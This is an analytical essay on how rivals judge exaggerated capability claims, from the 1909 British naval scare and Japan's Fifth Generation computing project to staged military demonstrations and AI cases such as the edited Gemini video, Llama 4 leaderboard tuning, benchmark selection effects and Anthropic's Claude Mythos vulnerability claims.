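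The Admiralty sought confirmation from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was by then a senior manager at the arms manufacturer Vickers. In early 1909 the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, the German navy's main supplier of heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

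Much of this was accurate. At the end of March, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy ministry, admitted to parliament that he had promised two contracts the previous autumn. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. According to Sondhaus, the shipyards laid down only one ship before that date, and only by a month.

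### From two contracts to seventeen ships

The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would be ready early, and that Germany might keep ordering ships ahead of its timetable. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, went further, estimating that Germany would have at least 21 dreadnoughts in July 1912 and might have 25 (The Spectator, 1909).

| Basis of the figure | German dreadnoughts in 1912 |
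|---|---|
| Published timetable, spring | 13 |
| Admiralty forecast, spring | 17 |
| Admiralty's highest figure, spring | 21 |
| Balfour, July | 21–25 |
| Actually ready, spring | 10 |

The Admiralty's main forecast was 70 per cent too high, and even the published timetable had overestimated the German fleet by three ships. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had to admit part of the error to Parliament in February 1911, as Hansard's *German Navy* (1911) records. Four German ships that he had expected in the autumn of 1910 were still unfinished, and he did not expect Germany to have 17 until the spring of 1913.

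The mistake was mainly about how fast Germany could build. The head of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and complete each in 30 to 36 months. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. Seligmann suggests that British visitors had seen the modern shipyards and Krupp's new workshops but knew little about what slowed construction. The German navy kept changing designs, inspectors arrived late, and the firms that monopolised armour plate rarely delivered on time. American analysts made a similar mistake fifty years later, when they forecast missile numbers from the capacity of Soviet factories.

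### Whether the Admiralty believed it

David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected that the navy exaggerated the danger to get a larger budget. Seligmann makes a good case against this. McKenna had come from the Treasury with a reputation for cutting military spending, and he risked his career by threatening to resign over the ships. One of the navy's senior admirals gave the forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to mislead. The navy still treated the early contracts as fact in an internal publication in 1913, long after the budget fight.

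The officials were sincere, but their forecast was unsound. They had good evidence that Germany had placed contracts early, but much weaker evidence that it could build quickly. Their first informant had also given them a harmless explanation for the early start. They assumed the worst partly because Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of the timetable. "We must have a large margin against lying," wrote Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head. Because Tirpitz had kept two contracts secret, the officials found it hard to believe his accurate statements about delivery dates.

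The Admiralty's forecast therefore looks more like a mistaken estimate than an exaggeration. Balfour's upper figure is harder to defend. At the time, the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called it a physical impossibility, according to *The Naval Scare of 1909* (Papers Past, 1912), which reprints an article from *The Economist*.

### Who wanted eight ships

H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning the government about Krupp's expansion since 1906. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by a group critical of the arms trade, says he had built a gun factory that stood idle for lack of orders. It argues that he had a profound effect on policy, because Asquith met him on 3 March 1909 and the government published a much larger naval budget about ten days later.

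The dates do not support such a large role for Mulliner. The cabinet had given preliminary approval to six new ships in December 1908, three months before the meeting. The Admiralty knew that Mulliner had something to sell. In 1906 a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and in 1908 Slade noted that Mulliner's latest information only confirmed existing reports. The navy was less careful about Dawson, whose employer also stood to gain from more warships. But Heath, who had no such interest, was the first to report the early contracts.

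Newspapers and politicians began campaigning before any of these reports arrived. In February 1908 the Conservative press called for seven large ships a year and asked whether Britain would surrender its command of the sea to pay for old-age pensions. The Navy League, a pressure group, demanded eight ships after a newspaper published an interview in which the Kaiser said most Germans disliked Britain. George Wyndham, a Conservative member of Parliament, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The opposition could use the German threat to attack the government's social spending, whatever the exact number of German ships.

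In March 1909 the government compromised between those who wanted six ships and those, including Winston Churchill and Lloyd George, who argued that four were enough. It ordered four and took powers to prepare four more if necessary. In July it decided to build all eight.

The false forecast cannot account for all eight ships. In May 1908, two months before the first rumours, Fisher and McKenna had already asked for at least four ships and preferably six, and their opponents in the cabinet were willing to accept four. The reports of early contracts probably helped the navy get the fifth and sixth, and the public alarm helped it get the last two.

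The official reason for the second four ships also changed. In a question recorded in Hansard (1911), Robert Harcourt, a member of Parliament, recalled that Asquith had justified them only by the possibility of 17 German ships. But Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* shows that when McKenna confirmed the order in July 1909, he stressed new Italian and Austrian plans for four large ships each. He also pointed out that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years and Britain only eight. These were better reasons than the forecast, because at that rate Britain would eventually have lost its lead even if no German ship had been ahead of schedule.

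*The Economist* blamed the scare for a permanent rise in spending. It calculated that by 1912 Britain's annual naval budget had risen by £12 million since 1908–09, and Germany's by only £3 million. The comparison understates Germany's increase, however, because it leaves out a jump in the German budget just beforehand, from £13.9 million to £17 million according to Sondhaus.

The scare may also have made later agreement harder. Arming All Sides quotes Tirpitz dismissing Churchill's proposal for a year's pause in shipbuilding as "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". But Tirpitz had long opposed negotiating with Britain until his fleet was complete, so he would probably have refused anyway.

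### Japan's Fifth Generation plan

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign scientists to Tokyo to hear about a plan for a new kind of computer. Engineers had by then counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of transistors. The fifth would reason from stored knowledge instead of mainly doing calculations. In April 1982 the ministry set up a research institute, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, with researchers on loan from Japan's large electronics companies.

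The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Rex has four legs because Rex is a dog and dogs have four legs. Existing machines performed about 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion. ICOT planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on a problem at once. The planners also hoped for machines that could understand continuous speech and translate with 90 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

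All of these were targets for the early 1990s. They showed what the government wanted and was willing to pay for, but they were not claims about what its technology could do. Foreign observers still had reason to take them seriously, because an earlier project backed by the same ministry had helped Japanese companies master advanced chip manufacturing. By 1982, those companies dominated the world market for the newest memory chips.

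Western accounts often gave the project's budget as $850 million over ten years. That figure assumed Japanese companies would contribute large sums alongside the government, which they were unwilling to do. The first three years cost less than $50 million, and by 1992 the government had spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million.

### The warning from Stanford

Many Americans learned of the plan from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a writer on AI. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. They wanted the United States to respond with a national programme and a national centre for the technology. They acknowledged that the Japanese plan was risky but thought even partial success would be very valuable.

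Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped to found two companies in the field. A national programme would have benefited his research and possibly his businesses. But his alarm was probably sincere, because the Japanese planners were relying on ideas close to his own. That also made him a poor judge of whether the project would succeed. If expert systems had narrower uses than he believed, he would overestimate both Japan's project and his own work.

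### The American and European responses

Four large Western programmes began within about two years of the Tokyo conference, and their supporters all pointed to Japan.

| Programme | Start | Planned or typical spending |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, a research consortium of American companies | 1982–83 | About $65 million a year in the mid-1980s |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | $600 million over the first five years |
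| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (then some $1.2 billion) over five years, half of it public |

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to spend $120 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative alone, about three times the Japanese project's eventual average. The agency's 1983 plan described its subject as "new-generation computing technology", which closely resembled the full name of ICOT, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology. But DARPA had funded AI research since the 1960s, and it wanted a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, none of which was a Japanese goal. The Japanese plan gave DARPA a good argument for more money, but the agency had its own military reasons to want these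 machines.

William Norris, the head of the computer company Control Data and an advocate of MCC, had favoured shared research for years because individual firms could not easily afford it. American competition law made such cooperation risky, and the Japanese example made it easier to argue for an exception. Congress passed a law in 1984 that reduced the legal risk. MCC also worked on chip design and packaging, where Japanese competition was already real.

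Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of large electronics companies before the Tokyo conference. The companies feared losing their home markets to American as well as Japanese firms. ESPRIT also covered much more than AI. The Community renewed it in 1988 with about twice the money, although the Fifth Generation looked much less threatening by then. This is strong evidence that ESPRIT did not depend on alarm about that project.

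Britain's Alvey programme has the closest link to the Japanese announcement. A British delegation attended the conference, and within months the government had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which recommended the programme in 1982. British officials were also concerned about how the United States would respond to Japan, so the expected American response was already becoming a reason for Britain to act. But British AI researchers had been short of money since a critical official report in 1973, and the programme also funded chips and software engineering. Without the Japanese plan, Britain would probably still have supported its computer industry, but perhaps later and with less money for AI.

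### What Japan had built by 1992

ICOT built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and roughly reached the lower end of its speed target. It also produced an operating system, a parallel programming language, and experimental programs for legal reasoning, genetics and theorem proving. Researchers elsewhere learned from some of this work.

The project did not produce machines that could converse or translate as the original plan envisaged. Its specialised computers had little commercial appeal, because ordinary workstations had improved quickly and ran software that people already used. In 1992 the ministry offered ICOT's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japan had not taken over the computer industry, and American companies led in personal computers and software, which were becoming the most important parts of it.

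Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning was therefore wrong about the main danger. The Western programmes may still have been worth their cost, since research can be useful even when the reason given for it is mistaken. Strategic Computing had cost about $1 billion by 1993, but DARPA did not meet its most ambitious goals either.

### Optimism about one's own technology

Officials who overstate a rival's prospects can be just as optimistic about their own. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) examines why the American military so often expects too much from new weapons too soon. For example, the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that officials and contractors had called revolutionary. It cancelled the gun in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too quickly.

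One cause is strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of forecasts to win approval or money. A programme manager's first concern is to avoid cancellation, because the manager can never demonstrate the value of a cancelled weapon. The manager also competes with other programmes and other armed services for the same budget, so admitting problems may help a competitor.

A manager can also give an overoptimistic forecast in good faith. People tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence, so they give a successful test more weight than a failed one. Military culture strengthens this bias by rewarding determination. According to a RAND study cited by Lin, managers of an Army programme that was cancelled after at least $19 billion had been spent felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

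A legislature voting on next year's budget usually cannot tell a sincere forecast from a dishonest one, and both may have the same effect on spending. Historians can sometimes tell them apart later, as Seligmann did using the Admiralty's private letters.

The newer companies that sell AI to the armed forces have a partly different incentive, because they often invest their own money before the government buys anything, though they still need customers and investors. Lin finds real successes, including software that predicts when aircraft parts will fail, and some bad failures. One experimental system for recognising missiles in images was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the number of missiles and the viewing angle changed, yet it assigned 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers.

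Optimism about its own technology can also lead a country to underestimate a rival. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets. American policymakers expected to keep this advantage for a generation, but the Soviet Union soon built its own version and put more warheads on its larger missiles. Advocates of a new weapon benefit from both overestimating the threat from a rival and underestimating how soon the rival could copy the weapon, because both errors make the weapon easier to justify.

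## Staged demonstrations and selected test scores

Someone who distrusts a forecast can ask for a demonstration, but the people giving it choose the task, the conditions and often the timing. Even an honest demonstration therefore shows the best the technology can do when its owners have arranged things to suit it.

An observer should learn less from a demonstration if a weaker actor could have staged the same thing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival has a working weapon, and that a rival with one would demonstrate it successfully 95 per cent of the time. If a rival without one could fake the result 60 per cent of the time, an apparently successful demonstration should raise the government's estimate only to 51 per cent. If fakes would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 93 per cent.

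A signal is cheap if a weak actor can send it about as easily as a strong one, and costly if a weak actor would find it much harder to send. This difference in difficulty matters more than the total expense. The Soviet air force used plenty of fuel when it flew its Bison bombers past the Moscow reviewing stand more than once in 1955, but a country with ten bombers could do that as easily as a country with forty.

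### The air show for General Vuillemin

In August 1938 Germany was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. That month General Joseph Vuillemin, chief of staff of the French air force, visited Germany on a long-standing invitation, and his hosts gave him a full display of the Luftwaffe, the German air force. He warned the French government that a war with Germany would destroy his air force in about a week, according to *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (2018). HistClo's *Munich Crisis* recounts that a demonstration of dive bombing especially shocked him because the French had rejected the technique as impractical. In London, The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938) welcomed his friendly reception as a relief from less agreeable German news.

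Germany had been staging air displays for years. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the Luftwaffe repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in mass formations, alongside fighters that had no suitable weapons yet. Its Do‑17 bomber outran several foreign fighters at air shows, but that aircraft was hand-built, and the mass-produced version had smaller engines and was considerably slower. British and French officials had underestimated German air power for years, but by the Munich conference in September 1938 they overestimated it. There, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Czech borderlands.

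Vuillemin's visit, during which the Luftwaffe exaggerated its strength, probably made a French concession easier, but it was not the main reason for one. HistClo notes that he was pessimistic before he went, and France had no way to get supplies to the Czechs. He also already knew that his own side was weak. French factories produced only about forty aircraft a month between the spring of 1937 and early 1938, according to MILAVIA's *French Air Force before WW2*.

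The visit did not start French air rearmament either. In February 1938 William Bullitt, the American ambassador in Paris, relayed word to President Roosevelt that the French air minister had decided to order American P‑36 fighters and buy a licence to build more. In June the minister promised a force of 2,600 aircraft, including 900 fighters, before April 1940, according to the Otago Daily Times' *French Air Force* (1938). France bought more foreign aircraft after Munich, but by then it was reacting to the whole crisis.

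Fear of the Luftwaffe helped to discourage France from fighting in 1938, but not from trying to catch up. France could not build an air force in the few weeks before Munich, so a general who expected defeat had reason both to advise against war and to ask for more aircraft.

### The missile-defence test of 1984

In 1983 the US Army was ready to make a failed test look like a success. Its Homing Overlay Experiment made four attempts to destroy a mock nuclear warhead in space by colliding with it. Just before impact, the interceptor unfurled a net of spokes 13 feet across, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by Army historians in The Eagle.

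*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits to give the Soviet Union an inflated idea of American missile defences. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the department dropped it before the third. All three interceptors missed their targets.

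On 10 June 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target. Nine years later, the New York Times reported claims by former officials that the department had rigged the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* gave the alleged motive as securing hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress, and The Independent described secret radio beacons that guided the two missiles together. But the auditors found that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The target carried a radar beacon for safety tracking, but the interceptor had no receiver for it, according to The Eagle.

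Even so, the conditions favoured the interceptor. Engineers had made the target easier to see in infrared, and the department did not tell Congress. The auditors considered the change reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. But an enemy would try to make its warheads harder to find, so the hit was weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform in a war. Ordinary overstatement was also more common than rigging. GAO's earlier audit, *Strategic Defense Initiative*, found that the office in charge of missile defence had inaccurately described some results of four of seven tests. In one case the office wrongly claimed that an interceptor had distinguished the target from other objects.

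The deception plan probably had no effect on Moscow, since it never produced a false hit. The wider missile-defence programme, which President Reagan had announced in March 1983, did have some effect. According to The Independent, the 1984 success had given Reagan important leverage over the Soviet Union in arms talks. The Soviet documents in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* give little support to this claim. When the two countries agreed in November 1984 to resume talks, the Soviet position had not changed significantly since 1983. A Soviet commission also concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

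The Soviet defence industry nevertheless used the American programme to promote its own projects. In July 1985 it won approval for extensive research on missile defence and space weapons, although most of the main projects were already under way. Soviet officials reacted more directly to an anti-satellite missile that the United States was flight-testing from a fighter aircraft. They approved a Soviet equivalent two weeks after the second American test in 1984.

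An inflated display helped to deter France, Khrushchev's missile boasts spurred the United States to build more, and the Army's plan to inflate its results had no effect. The effect of exaggeration depends partly on what the audience can do in the time it has, and partly on whether someone in the audience already wants money for a response.

### An edited video and a withdrawn claim

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to chat aloud with someone while watching him draw a duck and play games. Google had given the model typed instructions and still images from the footage. One instruction for rock, paper, scissors included the hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, and it published the typed prompts in a separate blog post, but most viewers saw only what looked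 like a fluent conversation.

Reporters explained the editing within days. In May 2024 OpenAI gave a live demonstration of a model that could talk and see through a camera, and Google showed a similar prototype, this time stressing that it had filmed in single takes. A rival who believed Google's first video would have been wrong about what Gemini could do that winter, but the technology it showed existed about five months later. The video probably did not make OpenAI hurry, because ChatGPT could already hold a spoken conversation and interpret pictures, and combining the two was an obvious next step.

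In October 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a claim about GPT‑5. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, had posted that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT‑5 had found papers in which people had already solved the problems, which the site marked as open because Bloom did not know of the solutions.

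Weil deleted the post. Searching the literature this well was useful, but it was not the ability he had announced. OpenAI's evidence did not support his claim, though he may simply have misunderstood it. Competitors soon realized the claim was false, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called the episode embarrassing. But dismissing OpenAI's mathematical ambitions because of the false claim would have been the larger mistake, as the company's work on the Navier–Stokes problem showed less than a year later.

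### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one called Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the ranked model was a special version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. It gave longer, livelier answers full of emoji, and voters liked them.

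The version that people could download did much worse than the special version that had earned the high rank. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT‑4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had labelled the special version as experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then changed its rules.

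Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving after disagreements about Meta's direction, so he was not neutral, but the leaderboard results support his main point.

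The affair may have changed spending at Meta more than at its rivals. Meta set up a new AI laboratory and paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, came to run the laboratory. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* links the overhaul to the reception of Llama 4. But Meta would have had good reason to change course even if the scores had been honest, because its released model had fallen behind. Competitors could download that model and see its weaknesses, so its rank gave them little reason to speed up.

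### How a true score can mislead

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in March 2025. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if every version is equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck in the voting typically moves its measured score by about 10 points either way (a standard deviation of 10). The best score from two identical copies will average about 1,206, from ten about 1,215, and from 27 about 1,220.

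Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model from their own company, Cohere, without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Four models from other developers ranked between them, so a company that reported only the higher score could have claimed to beat all four. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that difference may be real, and a developer that releases the better version has earned that part of its score.

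Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticises, as the paper discloses. The paper's simulation is also less convincing than its live test. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Developers can also raise a score by using more computing power on each question. At the Gemini launch, Google compared a score of 90.0 per cent for its largest Gemini model with 86.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT‑4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Gemini had produced 32 reasoned answers to each question and usually given the most common one, while GPT‑4 had answered once after seeing five sample questions. When Gemini answered the same way as GPT‑4, it scored 83.7 per cent, which was lower than GPT‑4's score. Google's technical report included both Gemini results.

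A model may also have seen the test questions during training. On a test of 200 questions, a model that can work out 60 per cent of the answers would score 70 per cent if it had memorised 50 answers and worked out 60 per cent of the other 150. The developer may not know that the questions were in the training data, because the data include so much of the internet.

A test score can also mislead when a model has been trained on similar questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget and varied how much of the training material came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent lifted the win rate on a test with similar requests from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The models had become better at answering Arena users, so a rival who took the higher score as a sign of general progress would overestimate them.

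### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A developer can get an impressive demonstration from a model that usually fails the task. If the model succeeds on 30 per cent of attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated success matters more to a customer who wants to leave the model unsupervised, and even a model that is right on 97 per cent of attempts has only an 89 per cent chance of being right four times in a row.

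*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models succeeded at least once and how often they succeeded every time. The exam, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try and could succeed at least once on every group. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

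*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that a model from one of Google's competitors led with 92.4 per cent. This makes the ranking more believable, because Google had no reason to invent a result that favoured a rival.

But the exam makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so they selected for failure much as a company selects for success in a demonstration. Pictures also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a business using a model only for text would see fewer mistakes.

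Consistency matters especially to military buyers. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter describes companies that market language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts, although the models still make things up. He urges the US Defense Department to build its own team to test such claims instead of relying on demonstrations.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical proofs are much harder to exaggerate. In a language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks them all. Finding a proof may take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check. A proof is a credible signal of capability because a developer whose model cannot solve the problem has nothing to submit.

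Inconsistency also matters less in mathematics. If a model fails 999 times and succeeds once, the checker rejects the failures, and the one correct proof is as good as any other. Choosing the best of many attempts is therefore a valid way to prove a theorem, although it distorts a leaderboard.

A developer can still exaggerate claims about a proof that Lean has checked. Readers have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the file does not assume what it should prove. Lean also does not check whether a result is new. If GPT‑5 had written correct Lean proofs for the ten Erdős problems, Weil's claim that they were unsolved would still have been false.

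A proof also doesn't show how much the computing cost, how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much people helped. Hidden human help is a serious possibility when a company demonstrates a scheduling chatbot, but it is a poor explanation for the solution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Kelly and colleagues mention AI's formally verified work on Navier–Stokes and a Lean version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as achievements at the upper limit of what models can do. A rival can be confident that such results are real and still badly misjudge how well the same models would handle a week of ordinary office work.

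## The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Outsiders could not check this claim, because only Anthropic and the organisations it chose could try Mythos. Governments, security experts and rival developers had to decide how much of the claim to believe.

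### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported thousands of previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

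Anthropic kept most of the details secret because describing a flaw before developers have repaired it helps attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of its notes, which reveals nothing about the flaw but would let Anthropic prove later that it had written the notes by that date.

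Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to repair their own systems, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic employees had already been using Mythos for six weeks. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), they began with an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The company also said that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, and decided separately to restrict Mythos.

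Holding the model back was weak evidence of its strength, because a company whose new model is barely better than its old one loses little by not selling it and may gain a lot of publicity. Sharing Mythos with Google and Microsoft was stronger evidence, because both companies develop competing models and their engineers could have found out that it was ordinary. But Anthropic chose the partners, and they had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it was giving them free access.

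### The charge of exaggeration

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast in April. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million. He accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate. Altman had an interest in belittling a competitor's model, so his remarks are weak evidence of what OpenAI privately believed.

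Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or given a false-positive rate, which is the share of reported flaws that are not real. She made the comments to The Observer, and they are reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. Without a false-positive rate, a large number of findings means little. A tool that reports 3,000 vulnerabilities has found 2,700 real ones if 10 per cent of its reports are false, but only 300 if 90 per cent are, and developers waste time on the false reports. Khlaaf added that withholding the model prevented independent experts from checking the claims.

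Other critics thought Mythos was only a modest improvement. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport recalled that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities. Mythos had scored 83.1 per cent on a security benchmark and Opus 66.6 per cent, which he considered solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often as Opus.

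Newport also cited an experiment by AISLE, a startup with its own AI security tools. Eight cheaper models, which anyone could download, all recognised a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a sign of Mythos's ability. But a reader of Newport's article pointed out that AISLE had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program.

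The best-known outside check came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used on phones, cars and servers. Someone with access to Mythos used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He thought all modern AI models were good at finding vulnerabilities, and Mythos seemed no better than the rest.

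Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws and earlier tools find 90 of them. A new tool that could have found 97 of the original 100 will add only about seven, so it will look disappointing even though it would have missed three flaws instead of ten.

Still, Mythos probably missed some flaws in curl. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Some of the five may be in code written after the Mythos scan, and Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Mythos found so little in May because there was almost nothing left to find.

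### What outside reviewers confirmed

Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic supplied one of the figures Khlaaf had found missing. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real vulnerabilities and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

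The false-positive rate in this sample was therefore 9.4 per cent, much lower than in the curl report. The update still included no comparison with ordinary security tools, but it reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The difference is impressive, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Khlaaf was not persuaded. According to the AI Now Institute, The Guardian reported in June that she had called the announcement "a marketing post".

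Whether Anthropic exaggerated depends on the evidence it had in April. By late May, reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source software, so the "thousands" in the announcement probably relied heavily on the model's own ratings.

Those ratings were too high. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity examined Anthropic's public record of reported flaws in September. Of the findings rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's developers, the model classed 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the developers only 51.3 per cent. But even if about 9 per cent of the 6,202 findings were false and only half of the others were serious, about 2,800 serious vulnerabilities would remain. Anthropic was probably right about "thousands", though it had not yet shown this when it made the claim.

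Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the low false-positive rate, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings and developers had fixed only 202. The withdrawn findings are 9 per cent of the 2,736 in the record but more than half of those with a final outcome. The second share could fall as developers work through the other 2,000 or so, because fixing a flaw may well take longer than withdrawing a report. Until they do, the record doesn't establish whether the false-positive rate is low or high.

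### Tests of two different versions

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, could test Mythos directly. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

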